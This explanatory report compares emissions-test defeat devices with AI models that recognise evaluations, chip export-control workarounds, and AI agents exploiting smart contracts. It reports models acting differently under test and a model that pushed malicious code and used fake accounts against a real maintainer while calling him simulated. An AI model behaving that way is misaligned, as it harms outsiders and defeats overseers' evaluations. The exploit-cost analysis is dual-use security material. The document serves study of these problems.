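Europe's main fix was to move part of the test out of the laboratory. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a test on public roads while carrying portable equipment that measures their emissions. The drive lasts 90 to 120 minutes and is split roughly equally between city, country and motorway driving. Traffic and weather make every trip different, so the software has no fixed pattern to match.

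The gap has narrowed a great deal. In 2014 the ICCT reviewed road measurements of 15 modern diesels and found average NOx emissions about seven times the European limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. The road test at first allowed new models to emit 2.1 times the limit, then 1.43 times from 2020 and 1.1 times from 2023. Roadside sensors, which a car's software cannot detect, have also measured much lower emissions from diesels approved under the new rules than from those sold just before.

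Europe still certifies fuel consumption in the laboratory, although on a more realistic cycle than before, and the official figures can be too low even without software that recognises the test. On-board meters in cars registered in 2021 showed petrol and diesel models using about 20% more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids used about three and a half times their official figures, mainly because the official calculation assumed that owners would charge them far more often than they did.

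The European road test also has published conditions. A trip counts only if temperature, altitude and acceleration stay within set ranges. A manufacturer can therefore design a car to run cleanly inside those ranges and let emissions rise outside them. The software only has to detect whether a valid test would be possible, not whether one is under way. This loophole matters less when the ranges cover more of ordinary driving, but a cold morning or a steep mountain road may still fall outside them.

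In September 2015 the EPA instead told manufacturers that it would add tests without disclosing their conditions. As at the airport, everyone could know that checks would happen, but not which ones. The drawback is that an honest manufacturer can't be sure in advance that a car will pass.

The general problem can be put in a formula. Let r be the share of test runs in which the car or AI model recognises the test, a the rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and b the rate in the others. The test measures

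ra + (1 − r)b

but the rule makers want to know b, the rate when nothing looks like a test. For Volkswagen, r was close to 1, so b had almost no effect on the result. If a test can be recognised, passing it is evidence only about behaviour under test. Partial recognition is also a problem. If a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, a measured rate of 2% means that it misbehaves in 20% of the rest.

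### AI models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write their defeat device, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. This can happen because tests often contain invented companies, oddly convenient temptations or tools that return inconsistent answers.

In 2025 Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed language models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had examined could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked to.

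A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act differently because of it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models do. The task offered a forbidden shortcut, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the added line was the only difference between the two conditions, so it probably caused Fable 5.2's drop.

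Volkswagen's cars did better in tests than on the road, but recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) tested whether six OpenAI models would respect a warning while working on a long task, and compared the results with how the same models behaved in similar situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

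The likely reason is that the models misunderstood what the test was for. Depending on the model, they mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real cases. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which gave them a reason to ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Announcing an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right objective substantially improved the results and naming the wrong one substantially worsened them. However, the test and real cases matched only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

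More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI has found that newer models recognise tests more easily, so they may identify an environment as artificial even if earlier models did not. Even in a simulation built from real conversations, a model can tell it is being tested if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers.

### Replaying an attack on a real person

In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. The model had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona".

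AISI (2026) announced its follow-up study in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The researchers restarted the model at the point just before it submitted the code, giving it a summary of its work and simulated tools that could not reach the internet. They edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

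Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. Yet with about four of them, it usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, in 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because the errors they identified all favoured continuing the task.

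They also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether other models would attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it concluded in its reasoning that its tools' results were made up. Each company's models are listed roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Called its tools' results fabricated |
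|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| Anthropic Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| Anthropic Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Anthropic Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Anthropic Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |

Recognising a test could distort these figures in either direction. A model that thinks its environment isn't real may attack more freely than it would in a real one, which may have inflated the figure for GPT-6 Astra. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead hold back. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

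### Better conduct or better recognition

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, and either explanation could account for the drop. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment (models more reliably acting as their developers intend). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement with Anthropic, which puts more weight on improved training.

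Suppose Opus 5 was no better than Mythos 5 and would attack in 60% of the runs it did not recognise as tests, but never in those it did. By the formula, it would have had to recognise more than 98% of the runs to bring its measured rate down to 1%. Mythos 5.1 would have had to recognise 99.5%. If Opus 5 recognised only 80%, it attacked in 5% of the remaining runs, a twelfth of Mythos 5's rate. So conduct probably improved as well, unless recognition was almost complete. Almost complete recognition is possible, given what AISI found in April, and models do not always mention that they suspect a test.

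Experiments on training give more direct evidence of better conduct than comparisons of whole models do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of the training, although a model might recognise that test too. The reasons models gave for not completing an attack also changed. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, while the newer Anthropic models mostly said that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. This is weaker evidence, because a model that suspected its conduct was being tested might say the same.

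Other tests give different estimates for the same models. When Anthropic simulated a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. That might mean they would have spared real victims, but Mythos 5 had made the same statement on the real internet. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's own replay of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs and three other models in 0% to 13%. The newer models do better in all these comparisons, but a rate that ranges from below 1% to 30% depending on the exercise is a poor guide to what they would do elsewhere.

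Researchers could separate the two explanations by interfering with a model's ability to recognise tests. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to this ability, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Doing the same to the newer models in AISI's exercises would show how much of their restraint depended on suspecting a test, at least as far as the method can remove that suspicion.

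Another approach is to measure real use, as the road tests did for cars and as Hsu and Arnesen did for warnings. That works for events that happen every day, but attacks by AI models on outsiders are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and testing, for signs that its models had reached the internet and done harm. It found four such incidents, all in hacking exercises that had internet access by mistake. Four incidents show that models will attack real systems, but they are too few to tell whether newer models do this less often.

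## Chip export controls: designing products to fit a limit

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed chips for China that stayed within the US export limits in every test and in everyday use, so it had nothing to hide, unlike Volkswagen, which had to hide what its cars did outside the laboratory. The chips still gave Chinese companies much of the computing power that the limits were meant to deny them.

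The defender is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department. It wants to stop China from using American chips to build AI for weapons, surveillance and military planning. BIS cannot follow every chip to its user, so it uses technical specifications as a proxy for the danger. Nvidia wants to keep selling to China, where in August 2022 it expected quarterly sales of $400 million, according to Fortune (2023). The first US restrictions put those sales at risk.

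### Moves and replies

The first limits combined two measures, link speed and a processing score. Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, in gigabytes per second (GB/s), and it matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of connected chips. The processing score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. Later limits used density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and memory speed, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory.

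| Date | Move | Measure and limit | Product's value | Months until the US replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US requires licences for advanced chips | Link speed of 600 GB/s together with a score of 4,800 | A100: 600 GB/s, 4,992 | – |
| November 2022 | Nvidia offers the A800 | Same | 400 GB/s, 4,992 | 11 |
| March 2023 | Nvidia offers the H800 | Same | 400 GB/s, about 16,000 | 7 |
| October 2023 | US drops link speed and adds density | Score of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92; a lower tier starts at 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 | A800: 4,992; H800: about 16,000 | – |
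| November 2023 | Reports of Nvidia's H20 appear | Same | 2,368, density 2.9 | 17 |
| April 2025 | US halts H20 sales, then allows them again in July | The H20's own memory and link speeds | 4,000 GB/s memory, 900 GB/s links | – |
| January 2026 | US considers H200 licences case by case | Score below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s | About 16,000, 4,800 GB/s | – |
| November 2026 | US restricts renting chips abroad | Combined score of 12,000,000 | About 750 H100s or H200s | – |

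The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only for chips that reached both limits, and BIS would normally refuse licences for China. Nvidia's A800 was an A100 with slower links. According to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The A800 went into production in the third quarter, so Nvidia must have started work on it before BIS published the rule.

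Nvidia then did the same to its next chip, the H100, and called the export version the H800. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* put its link speed at around 300 GB/s, but later specifications give 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek all used the H800. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, with software written to make up for the slower links.

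### Why products sit just below a limit

Suppose a regulator bans exports of any chip that scores 100 or more. A seller earns $50 in profit per chip for each point, and could sell 100,000 chips in the restricted country. At a score of 80 the seller makes $400 million, and at 99 it makes $495 million. One more point would add $5 million if sales continued, but the seller would lose the whole market. The best response is 99, even for a seller that shares the regulator's aims but cares slightly more about profit. A seller whose standard chip scores 120 will pay up to $495 million to develop a version that scores 99.

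The H20 fits this pattern closely. It does 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368. That is 1.3% below 2,400, where the lower tier began. The A800 had a wider margin, with links a third slower than the limit.

When a rule covers only products that meet two conditions, a seller can avoid it by failing either one, and will choose the change that buyers mind least. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could choose which one to stay under. Cutting the processing score would have made the chip worse at every task, while slower links between chips mainly hurt customers who connect many of them, and good software can recover part of that loss.

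### A new measure and a new gap

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the rule after learning that chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as chips above them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence for chips with a high processing score, whatever their link speed. The A800 and H800 both exceeded the new limit.

The new rule also covered density because, under a limit of 4,800 alone, a customer could replace one chip scoring 5,100 with three scoring 1,700. A 1,700-point chip now required a licence if its density was 5.92 or more, which means an area of 287 square millimetres or less. A larger chip with the same score, up to 531 square millimetres, fell into a lower tier. Exporters could still send lower-tier chips to China, but they had to notify BIS, which had 25 days to object. To avoid both tiers, the chip had to be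 larger than 531 square millimetres. Larger chips cost more to make, so replacing one powerful chip with several weak ones became expensive.

The H20 avoided even that. Nvidia kept the H100's large area of 814 square millimetres and cut the processing score by about 85%, which brought the density down to 2.9. BIS had dropped its limit on link speed, so the H20 could have the H100's full 900 GB/s, and its memory was faster than the H100's. A customer would need about seven H20s to match the processing of one H100, a serious handicap in training. But memory speed often matters more than processing when a model answers users' questions, and the H20 was well suited to that work.

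In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. The restriction lasted three months, and *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes its reversal. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (The Independent).

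That changed the defender's payoffs, because the government now earned money from the sales it was supposed to restrict. It later arranged a 25% share of sales of the H200, a far stronger chip whose processing score is more than three times the 2023 limit. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the H200 roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips.

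The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) is harder to design around than the earlier ones. It applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a company gains nothing by building a new chip that scores 20,999. BIS set the limit to fit existing products, and the AMD chip it names as an example, the MI325X, scores about 20,900. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and a seller may send China no more than half the quantity it ships to US customers.

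### What a product limit does not reach

Smugglers ignore the limits. Under the deterrence condition, a stricter limit may even encourage smuggling, because it raises the price of banned chips in China and therefore the smuggler's gain. Estimates of the volume are very rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

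Individual cases can be large. US authorities arrested the owner of a computer supplier over an alleged $300 million scheme to smuggle servers, according to a headline in Martin (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*. *University of Arizona grad takes helm of Nvidia* reports that they have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with priority access to Nvidia's chips, on suspicion of helping China obtain restricted ones.

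Renting chips is simpler, and until November 2026 it was generally legal. A Chinese company could use restricted chips over the internet if the chips stayed in a data centre abroad, such as in Malaysia. BIS knew this in October 2023, when it noted that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad and asked cloud providers for comments. BIS took another 37 months to impose a limit, more than twice as long as it took to respond to the H20.

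The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a combined score above 12,000,000. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers training a model on a Chinese company's behalf, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Another part of the rule covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

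A sharp limit on rented computing power encourages companies to stay just below it, as a sharp limit on chips does. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s in each of five separate data centres. It has 3,500 chips in total, but no single site exceeds the limit. BIS anticipated part of this and adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share work over a network. This criterion is sensible because sites training one large model together must exchange data constantly, so they would count as linked and exceed the limit. Answering users' questions does not require such links, so a company could still split that work between sites.

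Companies are already considering how to arrange their data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS would count them together and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers. BIS can act against arrangements it dislikes by requiring a licence, which it can do simply by telling a company that certain chips present an unacceptable risk, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November and gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence, so its results will not be visible before 2027.

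### Delay, higher costs and a rival industry

Supporters of the controls argue that they slow China down and make its AI more expensive. Chinese companies want more American chips than they can get. Alibaba asked to buy about 950,000 and received permission for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia's newer B300 chips because of the November rule, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Such companies have to wait, pay more or use weaker chips. None of this shows how many months the controls have delayed them, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and because engineers can partly compensate for weaker hardware, as DeepSeek's V3 shows.

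Critics say that the controls cost American companies sales and protect their Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang argued this for years as Nvidia's chief executive. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips had already taken over the domestic market by August 2026, when the first H200s were reaching Chinese customers. The controls probably contributed, since Chinese companies that cannot rely on American supplies have a strong reason to buy locally.

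But the Chinese government also worked for this result. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the United States licensed exports of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies. In July a US official told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Beijing was restricting imports to make its technology companies buy Chinese chips, and that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November without saying why. Relaxing the controls in 2026 therefore did little to win back the market. It is much harder to say whether Beijing would have shut out American chips if the controls had never existed.

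The lost sales have not hurt Nvidia much so far. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to October 2026, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut that revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects no effect on total revenue because so many other customers are waiting for chips. Both could be right if Jefferies is counting the demand that the rule removes and other buyers take those chips. The forecast also suggests that renting abroad had become several times more important to Chinese companies than legal imports, which were below $10 billion a year. The controls will cost Nvidia more if the chip shortage ends.

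### Limits on training computation

Laws on AI models use a similar proxy, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers chose it because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins.

| Rule | Limit in operations | What follows above the limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must test the model and report serious incidents | In force |
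| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Export licence for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), unless they are public | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Public reports on new models and reports of safety incidents; a published safety framework if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |

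The limits on chips and on training can be compared directly. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training uses 40% of that capacity, 750 H100s need about a year for 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years for 10²⁶. A Chinese company that stays within the November limit at one data centre could therefore slowly train a model that counts as a systemic risk in Europe, but not one that the Californian law covers.

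Some of the best models already fall below the higher limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits this account. The best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change roughly coincided with models that reason at length before answering and with more use of reinforcement learning, though we can't tell from the timing alone what caused it.

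### Gaming and obsolescence

The A800 and the 2026 Claude models both fell below a legal limit, but probably for different reasons. Nvidia slowed the A800's links to other chips because of the limit. This made the chip worse for customers, and Nvidia kept selling the faster A100 where the limit did not apply. A developer that finds a way to train an equally good model with less computation saves money, so it would do this even without a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations.

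Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The limit would become obsolete even though nobody had tried to get around it. This failure differs from the one Goodhart's law describes, because the measure would have stopped tracking the danger even if no reward or penalty had depended on it.

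AI developers also have less reason than chip sellers to stop just short of a limit. A chip that exceeds the limit can lose its whole market, while a developer whose model exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations has to file some reports. Some developers may still stay just below the threshold, and a cluster of training totals there could be a sign of it. Outsiders can hardly check for one, because companies seldom publish the totals and, according to Kaplan, public estimates for Claude have typically been too high.

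Lowering a limit helps when it has become obsolete but does little to stop gaming, because sellers will redesign their products to fit the new number. To counter gaming, a regulator can measure something closer to the rule's purpose, close the list to new products, as BIS did in January 2026, or add a broad standard like those in tax law. To keep a limit from becoming obsolete, regulators need to revise it regularly. California's law calls for a yearly review of its definitions, and the European Commission can change its limit or designate models that fall below it. Regulators could also test what a model can do instead of counting operations, but a model may detect the test.

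Technical progress can make a fixed limit on chips too strict, because the limit covers more harmless products over time. As chips improve, ordinary gaming hardware approaches scores that only data-centre chips used to reach. BIS foresaw this in 2023 and exempted chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres if they scored below 4,800. That figure is also fixed, so better gaming chips will eventually pass it. A fixed limit on training has the opposite problem, since it covers fewer of the capable models over time.

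Chip controls can still be useful when training becomes more efficient. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it both for the experiments that produce better algorithms and for the final training run. Limiting a country's total supply of chips restricts both, while limiting the training of a single model restricts only the final run.

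## Smart contracts: exploits that pay in cash

When Nvidia designed chips to fit an export limit, US officials could rewrite the rule or stop the sales, but when someone exploits a smart contract, there is usually no time to step in. A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money. It runs on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly. Anyone can send the program a request, and if the request meets the conditions in the code, the program pays out without human review. People use smart contracts to trade, lend and borrow cryptocurrency, and the contracts hold more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026).

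A flaw in a smart contract's code can let a stranger withdraw other people's money, which makes the flaw unusually easy to price. With most software, researchers can only guess what a flaw is worth, because that depends on who uses the program and what an attacker could do after breaking in. With a smart contract, they can copy the blockchain as it stood on a given day, run the attack on the copy and count the money taken. That amount is the attacker's gain in the deterrence condition, and the bill for running an AI model is much of the cost.

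### Past attacks, repeated by AI

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, released SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent receives a contract's code and a private copy of the blockchain, and has up to 60 minutes to make money from the flaw. Its profit must be at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency, so that tiny trading gains don't count.

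Together, ten models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. The real attacks are public and may have been in some models' training data, so the researchers looked separately at attacks that took place after that data ended. The models exploited 19 of the 34 contracts in this later group, for up to $4.6 million. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that were new to it, for $3.7 million.

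Xiao and colleagues prefer to measure attacks by the money taken, because attackers care about money and not about the number of flaws they find. A success rate would treat GPT-5's and Opus 4.5's attacks on one contract as equal, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also looked for every other place where the same flaw could be used.

But the dollar totals depend on very few contracts. That one contract accounted for nearly all of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million, and two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 were worth about $22,000 each. Xiao and colleagues report that the models' takings doubled every 1.3 months over a year, but that trend mostly reflects which models could exploit the two big contracts, and how thoroughly. The share of contracts exploited, which rose from 2% to 56% over the same year, is a steadier measure of progress.

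### A scan that barely paid

Every contract in the benchmark had a known flaw, so the results don't measure the cost of searching contracts that are mostly sound. To measure that cost, Xiao and colleagues started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on the blockchain Binance Smart Chain over six months of 2025. They kept only tokens that had public code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available for trading, which left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each examined all of them in simulation, and each found two exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 together.

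| GPT-5's scan | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of examining 2,849 contracts | $3,476 |
| Cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |
| Takings per flaw | $1,847 |
| Profit per flaw | $109 |

The whole scan would have made $218, a return of about 6%. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500, and if GPT-5 had found only that one, the scan would have lost almost $1,000. The $218 also doesn't account for the researchers' time or competition from rivals. A real attacker drained about $1,000 through one of the flaws four days after the AI agent found it, and an anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by the other and returned it to its owners.

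As in the example of the dog's name, an attacker who searches in bulk must pay for all the failures. At these prices, a flaw must bring in $1,738 on average to justify the search, which protects many small contracts. That protection may not last, because the amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the whole scan fell as much, the break-even value would drop to about $520. However, the researchers measured the fall only on successful attacks, and most of the scan's cost went on contracts where the agent found nothing. An attacker can also cut that cost by choosing more carefully which contracts to scan.

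### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Defenders can run the same scans, but they may earn less from them. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, modelled a race between an attacker and a defender who have the same AI tool. The defender is an outsider who hopes to earn a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw. Each scan costs c, a share ρ of contracts has a flaw, and a flaw is worth V to a thief. Each side has an even chance of finding it first. The bounty is a fraction b of V. The average payoffs per scan are

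attacker: ρV/2 − c

defender: ρbV/2 − c

With c = $3, ρ = 0.1% and b = 10%, the attacker breaks even when V is 2 × 3/0.001 = $6,000. The defender breaks even at ten times that value, $60,000. Both have the same costs and odds, so the gap comes entirely from the 10% bounty.

| Change to the model | Attacker breaks even at | Bounty hunter breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| A scan costs $1.22 | $2,440 | $24,400 |
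| One contract in 10,000 has a flaw | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| The bounty is 50% | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| The thief keeps only half the takings | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| The bounty hunter is first nine times in ten | $30,000 | $33,300 |

Cheaper scans help both sides and leave the ratio at ten. The paper elsewhere reports an average cost of $3.59 per run with its best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, which would raise the figures to about $7,200 and $72,000 without changing the ratio. Speed matters more. If bounty hunters nearly always got there first, a 10% bounty would be almost enough for them to do as well as thieves.

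There is some evidence that defenders could be quicker than attackers. Gervais and Zhou found that about half of the flaws behind 19 past attacks had been open for more than 24 days before the attack. In their simulation, o3-pro had a 47% chance of producing an exploit before the real attacker if it started as soon as the flaw appeared, and 21% if it started a week late. But those attackers were mostly human, and Gervais and Zhou acknowledge that the past data would no longer apply if attackers had the tool too.

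Money earned from one flaw also pays for the search for others. At $3 a scan, a thief who takes $100,000 can afford about 33,000 more scans, while a hunter who earns a $10,000 bounty for the same flaw can afford 3,300. Gervais and Zhou conclude that to close this gap, bounties would have to approach the full value of the exploit or defenders' costs would have to fall tenfold.

The model leaves out the contract's owner, the defender with the most to lose. An owner who scans the contract before releasing it doesn't have to race an attacker, and finding a flaw saves all of V if a thief would otherwise have taken it. In that case the scan pays when ρV > c, which is true of any contract holding more than $3,000, half the attacker's threshold. The tenfold disadvantage therefore applies to outsiders working for bounties, not to defenders in general.

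But the money in a contract often belongs to its users, and a developer who would bear only a tenth of a loss breaks even at $30,000. The same problem arose with the British cash machines. Making developers liable could solve it, and so could users refusing to deposit money in contracts that nobody has scanned.

The tests of the tool, called A1, are encouraging for both attackers and defenders. It reproduced 26 of 36 past attacks with at least one of six models, and the simulated takings came to $9.33 million. Again, most of the money came from one case, an attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Uranium Finance that accounts for $8.59 million. When Gervais and Zhou removed all the working parts of Uranium's code, o3-pro, o3 and Gemini Pro still confidently named the flaw, so they had probably read about it. The models failed this memory test on most other contracts, which suggests that they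 had solved those by analysing the code. The dollar total is therefore much weaker evidence of A1's ability than the number of attacks it reproduced.

### Finding one flaw or all of them

EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the crypto investment firm Paradigm, compares attack and defence more directly. It uses 117 serious flaws from 40 audits and scores AI agents separately on detecting, repairing and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the exploit tasks, while GPT-5, only about six months older, scored 33.3%.

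Agents did worse at detecting and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. OpenAI suggests that attacks suit them because the goal is explicit, and they keep trying until the money is gone. When auditing, they sometimes stopped after finding a single flaw. Repair is difficult because it has to remove the flaw and leave everything else working.

An attacker needs only one flaw, just as a tax adviser needs only one scheme that sells. Suppose a contract has three flaws, and an agent has a 70% chance of finding each one independently. It will find at least one flaw 97% of the time, which is enough for a theft, but it will find all three only 34% of the time. A defender who runs the same agent once will therefore usually miss at least one flaw that an attacker could use.

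The scores may exaggerate the difference. In the detection tasks, an agent gets credit only for flaws that human auditors had reported, because OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether an agent's other findings are real. The exploit scores may also overstate how well agents would do in real attacks. The flaws are public, so models may have memorized some of them, and the most widely used contracts have had far more scrutiny than those in the test. OpenAI has released several stronger models since February, so the absolute scores are out of date.

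### Report, sell or exploit

Someone who has found a flaw can report it, sell it or use it. Defenders offer bug bounties to pay people for reporting. A bounty has to cover the search costs of people who would never steal, and it has to be large enough to persuade those who might steal to report the flaw instead.

For a finder who cares only about the money, suppose that p is the chance of getting caught and having to give up the takings, and that F is the money equivalent of the punishment. Reporting is better than exploiting when

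bV > (1 − p)V − pF

If a bounty pays 10% of the amount at stake and the finder would pay $2 million to avoid prison, a 0.5% chance of capture is enough to make reporting a $10,000 flaw the better choice. For a $1 million flaw the chance has to exceed 30%, and for a $100 million flaw it has to exceed 88%. Prison sentences grow much more slowly than the amount at stake, so the contracts with the most money are the hardest to protect with bounties and the threat of prison.

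Selling passes much of the risk to the buyer. If p is 10% in the $1 million case, exploiting the flaw is worth $700,000 on average, and a buyer with the same prospects would pay up to that. In practice the price should be much lower, because buyers can't check the flaw without seeing it, and once they've seen it they don't need to pay for it. A seller can also sell the same flaw twice. Selling probably matters more for ordinary software, where a flaw in a browser, for example, doesn't yield money directly and the finder needs a customer to profit from it.

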